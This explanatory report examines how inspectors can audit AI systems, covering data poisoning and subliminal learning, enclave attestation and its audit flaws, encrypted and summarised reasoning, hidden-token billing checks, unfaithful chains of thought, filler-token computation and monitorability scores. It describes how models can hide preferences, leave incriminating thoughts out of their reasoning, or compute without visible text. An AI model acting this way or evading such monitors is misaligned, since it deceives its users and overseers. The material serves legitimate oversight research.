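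Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Their experiments don't show that 250 documents could give a model a subtle preference for one cloud company, which is harder to teach than gibberish. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, so the figure may not hold for larger models.

In other cases, an inspector could read every line of the training data and find nothing suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student often came to favour the same animal, although the numbers never mentioned it. A developer could in theory pass on a preference for its own cloud company in the same way.

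Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same underlying model, and it mostly disappeared when they didn't. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they saw it reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, and other researchers later reproduced it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by fine-tuning all the weights. The paper's tests of this explanation were limited to open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

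To assess this risk, an inspector needs to know which model generated the training data, and what instructions or fine-tuning that model had received. The EU template requires developers to name the models on the market that they used to generate data, but not to publish the instructions they gave those models.

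## Inspecting a pipeline whose data are encrypted

Searching training data works only if somebody can read them. Suppose the hospital now wants a chatbot to summarise discharge letters, and its lawyers insist that no outside company may see them. Several companies offer AI services for this and say that even their own staff can't read the data. That protects the patients, but it may also mean that nobody can tell an inspector what people are feeding into the system. The inspector then has to examine the software that handles the data.

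### Who each kind of encryption shuts out

Encryption in storage protects files from someone who steals the disk, but whoever runs the service normally has the key. Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers on the network, but the developer's server decrypts the data on arrival. An ordinary chatbot service uses both, so outsiders can't read the data, but the developer can, and often so can the cloud company whose machines the developer rents. Encryption can also shut out the customer, as when a provider returns its model's reasoning in a block that only the provider can decrypt.

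Neither kind of encryption protects data while the model is working on them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* points out that the weights are exposed then too, which worries developers who run models on other companies' machines. The usual remedy is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps other software out. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, explains that the model inside the enclave still works on unencrypted data with unencrypted weights. The program running there therefore determines what happens to the letters.

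If the developer can log in to that program or replace it unnoticed, the enclave shuts out only the cloud operator. It shuts out the developer too only if the program gives the developer's staff no access and the hospital can check that the enclave is running that program.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation provides that check. It is a signed report from the hardware stating which code is running in the enclave. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how this works in a service that summarises messages and suggests wording:

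1. **Measuring the code.** As the server starts, the processor computes a digest of the firmware and the core of the operating system. A digest is a short number that changes if anyone changes even one character of the code. Each layer of software then checks the digest of the next before starting it, up to the program that runs the model.
2. **Signing the report.** The user's phone sends a random number. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the processor signs a report that ties together the measurements, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key unique to that chip.
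3. **Checking the report.** The app contains the root key of AMD, which makes the processors, and uses it to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match values that Cloudflare, an outside company, has logged and signed.
4. **Releasing the data.** The phone and the enclave agree on an encryption key that nobody else has, and only then does the phone send the messages. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

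Developers can protect weights in a similar way. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a service releases the key to a model's weights only to an enclave that passes attestation, so the company operating the machines never sees the weights unencrypted.

Any of these steps can go wrong while the report still looks valid. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken its measurements. A malicious Meta employee could have added a line to that file to load a program that copied every message to another server. The measurements also left out the tables that describe the computer's hardware to its operating system. An attacker could have forged a table to add a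 fake device with access to the enclave's memory.

The signature had other problems. The phone took the firmware's version number from the report rather than from AMD's certificate, so an attacker running old firmware with known security flaws could claim to have the latest version. The report also lacked the random number at the time, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the phone would have accepted any AMD processor of the right type, including one an attacker had compromised elsewhere.

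Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational. An inspector told that a service is attested should ask for a list of everything the server loads and ask which items the measurement leaves out.

### Apple's published software

Checking a server's code against a published digest achieves little if nobody outside the company has read that code. Apple tackled this problem with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. In its 2024 description of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, the company commits to publishing the software image of every production build, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables.

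Apple also enters the digest of each release in an append-only log. Such a log typically computes a new fingerprint of the entire list with each new entry. If Apple removed or altered an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match the ones other people had saved. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. To spy on users with special software, Apple would therefore have to put that software in the public log or defeat the attestation.

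Outside researchers can download a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on a Mac. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), they can use it to inspect releases, check the log's consistency, and modify and debug the code. They can confirm, for example, that the servers have no remote login for staff. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's network address, and it encrypts each request for only some of its servers. This makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a particular person's requests to it.

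Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image. During that time, iPhones may be sending data to software that no outsider has inspected. Outsiders would eventually discover a deceptive release, but only after it had handled many requests.

An outsider has used the published software to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Drinor Selmanaj, the security company's founder, examined the program that sets up a server as it starts. The program unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside them. By repeating "go up one folder" in a file name, an attacker could write files elsewhere on the server with full administrator rights. In Apple's published source code, the function that should have validated the configuration was empty, and the check on the archive's digest was optional. Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect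 the server's telemetry to another machine. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private*, reports that the telemetry included data linked to the AI requests the server was processing.

Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000. The attack required control over the server's configuration, so the attacker would most likely have been an insider, whom the design is supposed to stop. The flaw was in genuine Apple software, so checking the measurements would not have led an iPhone to reject a server that ran it. But Selmanaj would probably not have found the flaw without the published code and the research environment.

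### Google and WhatsApp

Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing have similar aims to Apple's service but let outsiders check less. The table is based on the companies' own documents, and Google's document is from November 2025.

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user's device checks | The server's measurements match the public log | The server has a secret key, which Google releases after its own attestation check | The server's measurements match entries that Cloudflare has signed |
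| What outsiders can examine | Every production build, some source code, research tools | Digests of the server programs, some open-source components, a summary of an outside review | Server programs, if Meta accepts them as eligible researchers |
| What they can't examine | Releases that Apple has logged but not yet published | The attestation evidence | Weights and system prompts |

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* on a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. They conclude that the design protects users well from a rogue employee. Google as a whole could still expose users' data, because one of its central systems decides which servers are genuine and could approve a modified one. The reviewers consider this unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run the model.

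The problems the reviewers highlight in Google's system are milder than those in WhatsApp's. For example, an attacker might identify a user from the timing of network traffic, though the reviewers thought this would be hard to do. But the review did not cover the AMD-based platform that Google's enclaves run on, and several of the worst problems in WhatsApp's system were in how Meta had set up the same AMD technology.

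Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that outside experts will later be able to inspect the attestation evidence. It also says that the system discards a user's data at the end of each session, so that an intruder can't obtain old conversations. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. This memory gives an intruder more data to look for, however well Google protects it.

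WhatsApp's main advantage over Google's 2025 design is that another company, Cloudflare, keeps the list of approved software. But Meta acknowledges that the list is a simple log without a Merkle tree, a mathematical structure that lets outsiders efficiently detect a rewritten history, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. The model can also send up to five unencrypted web search queries per prompt from the enclave to Meta, each up to 100 characters long. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query based on a discharge letter could easily include a rare diagnosis. Users can turn web search off.

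NCC Group also reviewed the WhatsApp service, spending 115 person-days on the work according to its *Public Report* (2025). According to heise online, NCC Group and Trail of Bits both concluded in their reviews that the system's security ultimately depends on trust.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation lets a user confirm only that the server runs the approved version of the code, which may still have flaws that make it unsafe, as Selmanaj's discovery shows.

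Attestation also cannot show that the weights are harmless. Meta logs a digest of each model and system prompt but keeps the contents private. A provider that silently swaps the model has to log a new digest, which gives an inspector much stronger evidence of a change than a statistical comparison of answers. But a model trained to recommend its developer's own cloud company would pass attestation every time, because the signed report proves only that everyone is getting the same model.

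The third problem is the hardware maker. AMD could in principle sign a false report or build a chip that leaks data, and Meta says that defending against collusion with its hardware suppliers is out of scope. According to Meta, the NVIDIA processors it uses also don't encrypt their own main memory or the links between them when several work on one request. An attacker would need physical access and unusual equipment to exploit either gap. For AI chips that don't fully support enclaves, Anthropic has described a design in which a small trusted program decrypts the data and passes them to the chip.

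Apple has reduced its dependence on any single manufacturer for part of its service. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some requests would run on Google's servers, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised must rest on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. It was still phasing in the full protections during the summer preview. On its own servers, Apple designs the chips and writes the software, though an outside observer monitors the hardware checks before a server goes into use.

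Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware. The hospital would encrypt a letter, the server would do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and only the hospital could decrypt the result. For large models this is still far too slow. Anderson and colleagues say that such techniques can handle simple tasks such as generating a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. They reach the same conclusion about splitting the work among several companies so that none of them sees the data. These are rough estimates from 2025, but the gap is so large that a hospital would have good reason to be very sceptical of any claim to run a leading chatbot this way.

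### Training on data that nobody else sees

Cryptography takes much less computation when the server only has to add numbers, and in some kinds of training the server does little else. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, called an update. A coordinator combines the updates and sends out the improved model. The hospital's letters would never leave the building, but an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation therefore hides each update and lets the coordinator learn only the sum.

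Suppose hospitals A, B and C are training a model together, and their updates to one weight are 2, 3 and −20. C's update is harmful, either by mistake or on purpose. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask: 17 for A and B, 42 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. In each pair, the first hospital adds the mask to its update and the second subtracts it from its own.

| Hospital | True update | Message to the coordinator |
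|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 17 + 42 = 61 |
| B | 3 | 3 − 17 + 8 = −6 |
| C | −20 | −20 − 42 − 8 = −70 |
| Sum | −15 | −15 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The coordinator may notice that a sum of −15 is unusual, but it can't tell which hospital is responsible. If the updates had been −22, 3 and 4, and the mask for A and C had been 66, the three messages would have been the same, but A would have been responsible. Real systems mask every weight this way, using random numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that each message on its own looks completely random.

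The extra communication is modest. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, calculated that 1,024 participants with about a million numbers each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without masks. Their protocol also works when participants drop out halfway and leave masks that don't cancel.

The coordinator can limit the damage from a bad update by capping its size. If no hospital may change this weight by more than 5, C can lower the sum by only 5 instead of 20. Since the coordinator can't see the updates, each hospital has to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested such a system in *EIFFeL*. With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, the system trained a model to recognise handwritten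 digits as accurately as if there had been no attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. That model is tiny compared with a language model, and the computation required grows with the number of weights.

An update can stay within the limit and still do harm. C could send −5 in every round, which would add up to −100 over 20 rounds unless the other hospitals' updates moved the weight back. The proof also doesn't cover the data C trained on. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger phrase, so a malicious participant may not need an unusually large update.

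The coordinator can also test the combined model after each round, though tests will miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Or it can divide 1,000 participants into 20 random groups and compare the groups' sums. An unusual sum narrows the search to 50 participants, but smaller groups give each member less privacy.

An enclave can add up the participants' contributions without masks. Tandon (2026) describes a Google system in which enclaves process data from users' devices and release only statistics that meet conditions for anonymity. A program in such an enclave could examine each contribution separately and reject bad ones without showing any of them to anyone, which is impossible with masks alone. But the participants then have to trust the hardware maker again.

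### Privacy and the detection of misuse

If a developer can't read its users' conversations, it can't see when they use the chatbot to plan a crime or when the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice. The dispute over how much this matters gained wider attention in 2026 with WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with Meta's chatbot. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* quotes WhatsApp head Will Cathcart as saying that people want answers on personal subjects but are uncomfortable sharing the details with a company. Alan Woodward, a University of Surrey security expert, agreed that such questions should stay private but worried about a lack of accountability for the answers. Critics cited in Digital Watch's *WhatsApp introduces private AI chat mode for Meta AI conversations* argued that missing records could hinder investigations after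 someone comes to harm. Meta replied that its safeguards block harmful requests.

Meta's reply is reasonable for a single request, because a filter can run inside the enclave. Google's service checks answers this way before sending them. Meta's service can run classifiers on what users write, and it hides the amount of traffic to the classifiers so that staff can't guess the results.

Spotting a pattern across many requests is much harder, because Meta's service keeps nothing between requests and admits users with anonymous credentials. Someone could split a harmful task into twenty innocent-looking questions and start a new conversation for each, and the filter would check each one separately. Meta's staff also can't read the conversations that the filter wrongly allowed, so they have to find its weaknesses some other way.

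The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it may be possible to enforce rules without giving up privacy. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests building the rules into the process that runs the model, so that nobody has to collect or read chats. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy begged MIRI not to pursue this, because governments could easily turn such monitoring into surveillance of everyone. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also lists abuse monitoring among the things that users of such clouds still have to trust.

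Publishing the software would answer part of that objection. If a government ordered a company to make its filter report certain topics instead of just refusing them, the new program would have a new digest, and researchers could read the code and find the change. This check would work less well if the company kept the filter's model private, as Meta does with its models. Researchers would see that the model had changed but not which topics the new version flagged.

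Users can also keep the records themselves. WhatsApp lets them turn on reports that contain the messages they sent to Private Processing, the responses, and the attestation for each server involved. A hospital could give such a report to an investigator after a bad summary. The signatures Meta lists in the report cover the hardware and software but not the response, so Meta could still dispute what the model wrote. The reports are off by default, and someone misusing the service has no reason to turn them on.

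## Working with reasoning that the provider withholds

The chain of thought is the text most likely to explain how a model reached its answer. A record of only the question and answer does not explain this. When the hospital asks which cloud company should store its records, the chain of thought may cover prices, certifications and contract terms, and perhaps the fact that the model's developer owns part of one of the companies. The hospital pays for all of this text, but the leading providers show the hospital a summary at most.

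### From visible reasoning to summaries

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows several full chains as demonstrations but says that users would see only a summary written by a model. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, developers who used o1 through the API didn't get the summary.

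In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and showed every user the whole chain of thought, which proved very popular. For a few months, Google and Anthropic were nearly as open. Google displayed the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning through the API. Google then switched to summaries in 2025. Anthropic did the same with its Claude 4 models, which return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026).

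Developers had been using the raw reasoning to find where a model went wrong. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes one who could no longer diagnose problems accurately without it. Google staff conceded in the forum thread *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging.

By late 2026 the three companies' practices had become very similar. The table draws on API guides from OpenAI (covering GPT-6.2 Astra), Anthropic (*Thinking*, covering Claude Fable 5.2) and Google (*Gemini thinking*, covering Gemini 2.5 and 3).

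| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Not available | Not available under any setting | Not available through the API |
| Summary | On request; some models require a verified organization | On request for newer models; a different model writes it | On request |
| Encrypted copy | Included by default when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation | Included with each block of reasoning | Included with each block of reasoning |
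| Price of hidden tokens | Same as visible output | Same as visible output | Added to the price of visible output |

Anthropic's newer models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. An inspector who gets this refusal has learned about Anthropic's policy, not about anything the model is concealing.

Anyone who runs an open model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can still read its chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the raw text and adds that the company's hosted models won't offer it "for the time being". Even a complete chain may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, but a reader can at least search it for mentions of the developer's investment.

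Summaries are much weaker evidence. OpenAI confirmed in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that its o3 model sometimes leaves them out. This happened particularly when the request let the model use tools. Summaries also omit most of the reasoning text. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got around the encryption and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning they recovered.

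Suppose the chatbot's reasoning mentions the developer's investment in 5% of answers about cloud companies, and one in five of those mentions appears in the summary. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, the hospital's adviser would need to read 59 raw chains or 299 summaries. If the summarizing model has been told to leave out anything about the developer's investments, no number of summaries would be enough. A mention in a summary is therefore worth following up, but a long run of summaries without one is only weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't mention the investment.

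### How an encrypted reasoning block works

Providers send customers the encrypted copy because the model may need its earlier reasoning again. The model itself remembers nothing between requests. Either the provider stores the conversation, or the customer's software resends it each time. Some customers don't allow the provider to store anything, and the hospital is probably one of them. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) describes the solution for such customers. If the hospital's software lets the chatbot look up prices, it works like this:

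1. The hospital sends its question. The model reasons about it and asks for the two companies' current prices.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it along with the request for prices. The server keeps no copy.
3. The hospital's software looks up the prices and sends them back with the original question and the encrypted block.
4. The server decrypts the block in memory, without writing it to disk, and the model continues from where it stopped. The server then discards the reasoning and encrypts any new reasoning for the hospital to carry.

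OpenAI found that giving a model its earlier reasoning back improved its results on SWE-bench, a programming test, by about 3%.

Anthropic and Google both put the encrypted reasoning in a field called "signature". The name is a little misleading because only the provider can check a reasoning block, whereas anyone with AMD's public root key can check the signature on an attestation report. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) examined blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and found what looked like random characters. The blocks get longer when the model thinks harder, and the API rejects altered blocks.

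The hospital can therefore see that a block exists, roughly how long the reasoning was, and that the provider accepts the block when the hospital sends it back. It can't confirm that the block contains what the model wrote, that the summary matches it, or that the billed token count is correct.

This can surprise people who believe they are keeping full records. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's programming tool to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna learned that the full text was available only under an enterprise agreement, and warns readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail.

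I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

The encrypted reasoning blocks are still worth keeping. The provider can't alter the hospital's copy, and a court or regulator could later order the provider to decrypt it. This would work only if the provider still had the key and someone independent watched the decryption.

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the rules for reusing blocks in 2026, and both give distillation as a reason. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API drops a block if the customer has changed the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets a similar rule. With Fable 5.2, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one, which helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing private information. An outside evaluator therefore can't continue the hospital's saved conversation in an unlinked account with the model's earlier reasoning intact, so the hospital has to run that test itself.

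### The case for hiding reasoning

In 2024 OpenAI decided to hide the chain of thought, arguing mainly that this would keep it useful for monitoring. A monitor is a person or program that reads the chain of thought for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user, and it is useful only if the model writes its thoughts freely. If a developer penalized the model in training for writing "the customer won't notice", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and deceive the customer anyway. A developer that shows the reasoning to millions of users has a strong incentive to penalize such sentences, along with anything rude or embarrassing. OpenAI said that it could not train the chain to follow policies or please users. It also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding it.

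The incentive is real, but a developer can still train hidden reasoning to look acceptable. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it made o1 safer by "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought", which seems to conflict with the promise. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about its rules but never penalized it for unwelcome thoughts. Outsiders can't check this without the training records.

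Competition better explains the current rules. Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts, and that a model trained this way can gain abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. OpenAI had already released the weights of gpt-oss, so it had much less to lose by letting people read that model's reasoning.

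Whatever the motive, everyone else has to trust the developer to read the hidden text, notice problems and act on them. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* objects that outsiders have few tools to check whether a summary is faithful to the full chain. The hospital has a particular reason to worry, because if a monitor like OpenAI's found that the chatbot kept thinking about its developer's cloud investment, the finding would go to the company that profits from the bias.

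The post proposes a compromise in which safety researchers, regulators and businesses with critical applications could see the full reasoning while the public could not. Google staff were sympathetic to part of this in *Massive Regression*, saying they could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more while reasoning.

The compromise addresses most of OpenAI's argument in the case of external evaluators, a few of whom have already received raw reasoning. A handful of people reading in confidence put far less pressure on a developer than millions of users do. But an evaluator who publishes an alarming passage still gives the developer a reason to train such passages away. Evaluators should ask the developer to promise not to do that, and should choose the conversations themselves, or they may see only the reassuring ones.

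Giving business customers the same access is riskier, because a distiller can pose as a business. A provider could instead decrypt a customer's saved blocks for an evaluator that both sides accept. The evaluator could then tell the hospital whether the reasoning behind its answers mentioned the investment, without showing the reasoning to a rival posing as a customer.

### Estimating the number of hidden tokens

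Customers can try to check how much hidden reasoning they are paying for. When OpenAI asked its o4-mini model for a joke, the model produced 148 output tokens, 128 of them hidden. As soon as o1 came out, the developer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that it was frustrating to pay for tokens without seeing them.

Customers can pay large sums for reasoning they can't see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of the cost, or at least $40,063. If 30% of the hidden tokens on that bill were invented, the customer would have overpaid by $12,019. If the provider had instead added 30% to the true number, the overpayment would be about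 $9,245. These overpayments are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't accuse OpenAI of overcharging.

Their method, PALACE, estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. They train a small language model on examples that include the full reasoning, so that it learns how much reasoning each kind of question takes. If the true count is y and the estimate is ŷ, the model's reward in training is:

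R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y)

An estimate of 800 for a true count of 1,000 earns 0.8, and an estimate of 2,000 or more earns nothing. A separate program sorts the questions by subject and selects a version of the estimator tuned for that subject. The auditor then compares the estimate with the number on the bill. These are the results for an estimator with 3 billion weights:

| Type of question | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per answer | Error in the total |
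|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

PALACE is too inaccurate to use in disputing the charge for a single answer, since about four in ten of its medical estimates were off by more than a third. Over many answers the errors partly cancel, so it could probably detect a bill inflated by 30%, but not one inflated by 5%.

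PALACE's totals may be less accurate in practice than in these tests. A much simpler program that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer was off by 79–87% per answer in the three harder subjects, yet its totals were within about 2% in all four subjects. Wang and colleagues think it had memorized the typical length of reasoning in each dataset, which works when the test questions resemble the training questions. PALACE's totals may have benefited in the same way, and a real customer's questions may not resemble the training questions.

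The method also needs the provider to supply genuine examples of its model's reasoning, and a provider that wanted to overcharge could pad those too. Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on the visible reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model derived from it, so its accuracy on a closed model is unknown.

The encrypted blocks offer a rougher but free check. Their size depends on how much reasoning the model did, so a customer can plot it against the reported number of tokens over many requests. If the reported numbers jump by 30% while the blocks stay the same size, the customer has good reason to ask the provider why. A provider could defeat this check by padding the blocks.

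### Checking the count against committed data

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check: the provider commits to the hidden tokens before anyone questions the bill. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them.

The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks of a few hundred tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token, and the block around it, into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then computes a digest of each token's embeddings, pairs the digests, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until only one, the root, is left. It sends the root to the auditor.

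With four tokens, the provider combines digests 1 and 2 into one digest, 3 and 4 into another, and those two into the root. To check token 3, the auditor asks for its embeddings, digest 4, and the combined digest of 1 and 2. The auditor uses these to recompute the root, and if it differs from the root the provider sent earlier, the provider has changed something. For 4,096 tokens, each check needs only 12 digests besides the embeddings.

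A dishonest provider could still commit to padding. CoIn therefore uses two small classifiers, one to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and one to check whether the block is relevant to the answer. If a response fails, the auditor samples more blocks, and accuses the provider only if the response keeps failing until no blocks are left.

The better version of CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses on average when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but it detected 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. An auditor who checked five such responses would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one, if the results were independent.

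Honest responses can fail too, partly because real reasoning includes passages that have little to do with the final answer. On honest text, the block classifier was wrong 12% of the time and the token classifier 17%. Sampling more blocks reduces false accusations, but one flagged response still proves very little, so an auditor should compare the share of flagged responses with the share expected from an honest provider.

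An audit also reveals some of what the provider wants to hide. Checking an honest response exposed the embeddings of 38–49% of its blocks, depending on block size. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from these embeddings and recovered its general meaning but not its wording. If an honest response fails the audit, the provider may have to show the user the original reasoning to justify the charge.

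CoIn depends on the provider's cooperation, and the root proves only that the provider hasn't changed the data since committing to it. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider in control of the whole process can choose what to commit to, and could use a cheap model to write plausible padding. A program that counted the tokens inside a secure enclave would solve this problem if outsiders could inspect the program and check its attestation.

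## Judging reasoning that the model does not write down

Suppose the provider decrypts every reasoning block for the hospital's adviser to read. In them, the model recommends the cloud company in which the chatbot's developer owns a stake, but never mentions the stake. The adviser still can't conclude that the stake didn't influence the recommendation, because a model can reach an answer in its activations and then write a plausible argument for it.

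A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers can't directly observe what determined the answer, so they put a likely influence in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

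Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the test design is still useful. The adviser could ask the chatbot the same question with and without a sentence about the developer's investment. If the sentence changes the recommendation and the chain of thought doesn't mention the investment, the chain is unfaithful. This test wouldn't reveal a preference that fine-tuning had built into the weights, because the preference would affect both versions of the question equally. To detect one, the adviser needs the earlier test, which swaps the companies' names.

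### Computation that leaves no text

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether models can do useful work while producing no meaningful text. They showed 13 models ten solved examples, then told them to answer problems immediately. The problems were either multiplications of two four-digit numbers or chains of five to seven arithmetic operations. In one condition, they inserted filler between the question and the answer, usually the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about the problem, but it gave the model more tokens to compute over.

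| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves. The model's API doesn't let them write the start of its answer.

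In a second task, Baherwani and colleagues used the system prompt to tell Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success rate from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its other answers less accurate, and nothing in the output showed the check. But the check is easy, because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model needed to look only at their last digits. Filler made no significant difference on a harder rule about remainders after division by three.

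The gains are also small compared with those from a written chain of thought, and extra computation may not explain all of them. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. The study therefore shows that models can do some computation that doesn't appear in their text, but not that they could plan anything elaborate this way.

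The scores without filler may worry an inspector more than the scores with it. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right with no chain of thought and no filler, so it does not need written reasoning for problems of that size.

### How to score a chain of thought

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought. It is a looser requirement than faithfulness, since a chain can leave out much and still reveal the behaviour that matters. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI uses to measure it. One model does a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, and a grader supplies the right answer. Some tests, like those of Chen and colleagues, include a planted hint, and the question is whether it changed the result. In others, the question is which steps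 the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work. A monitor that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

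OpenAI runs each test with the monitor seeing only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or all of it. Comparing the results shows how much the chain of thought adds to what an observer could learn from the model's behaviour.

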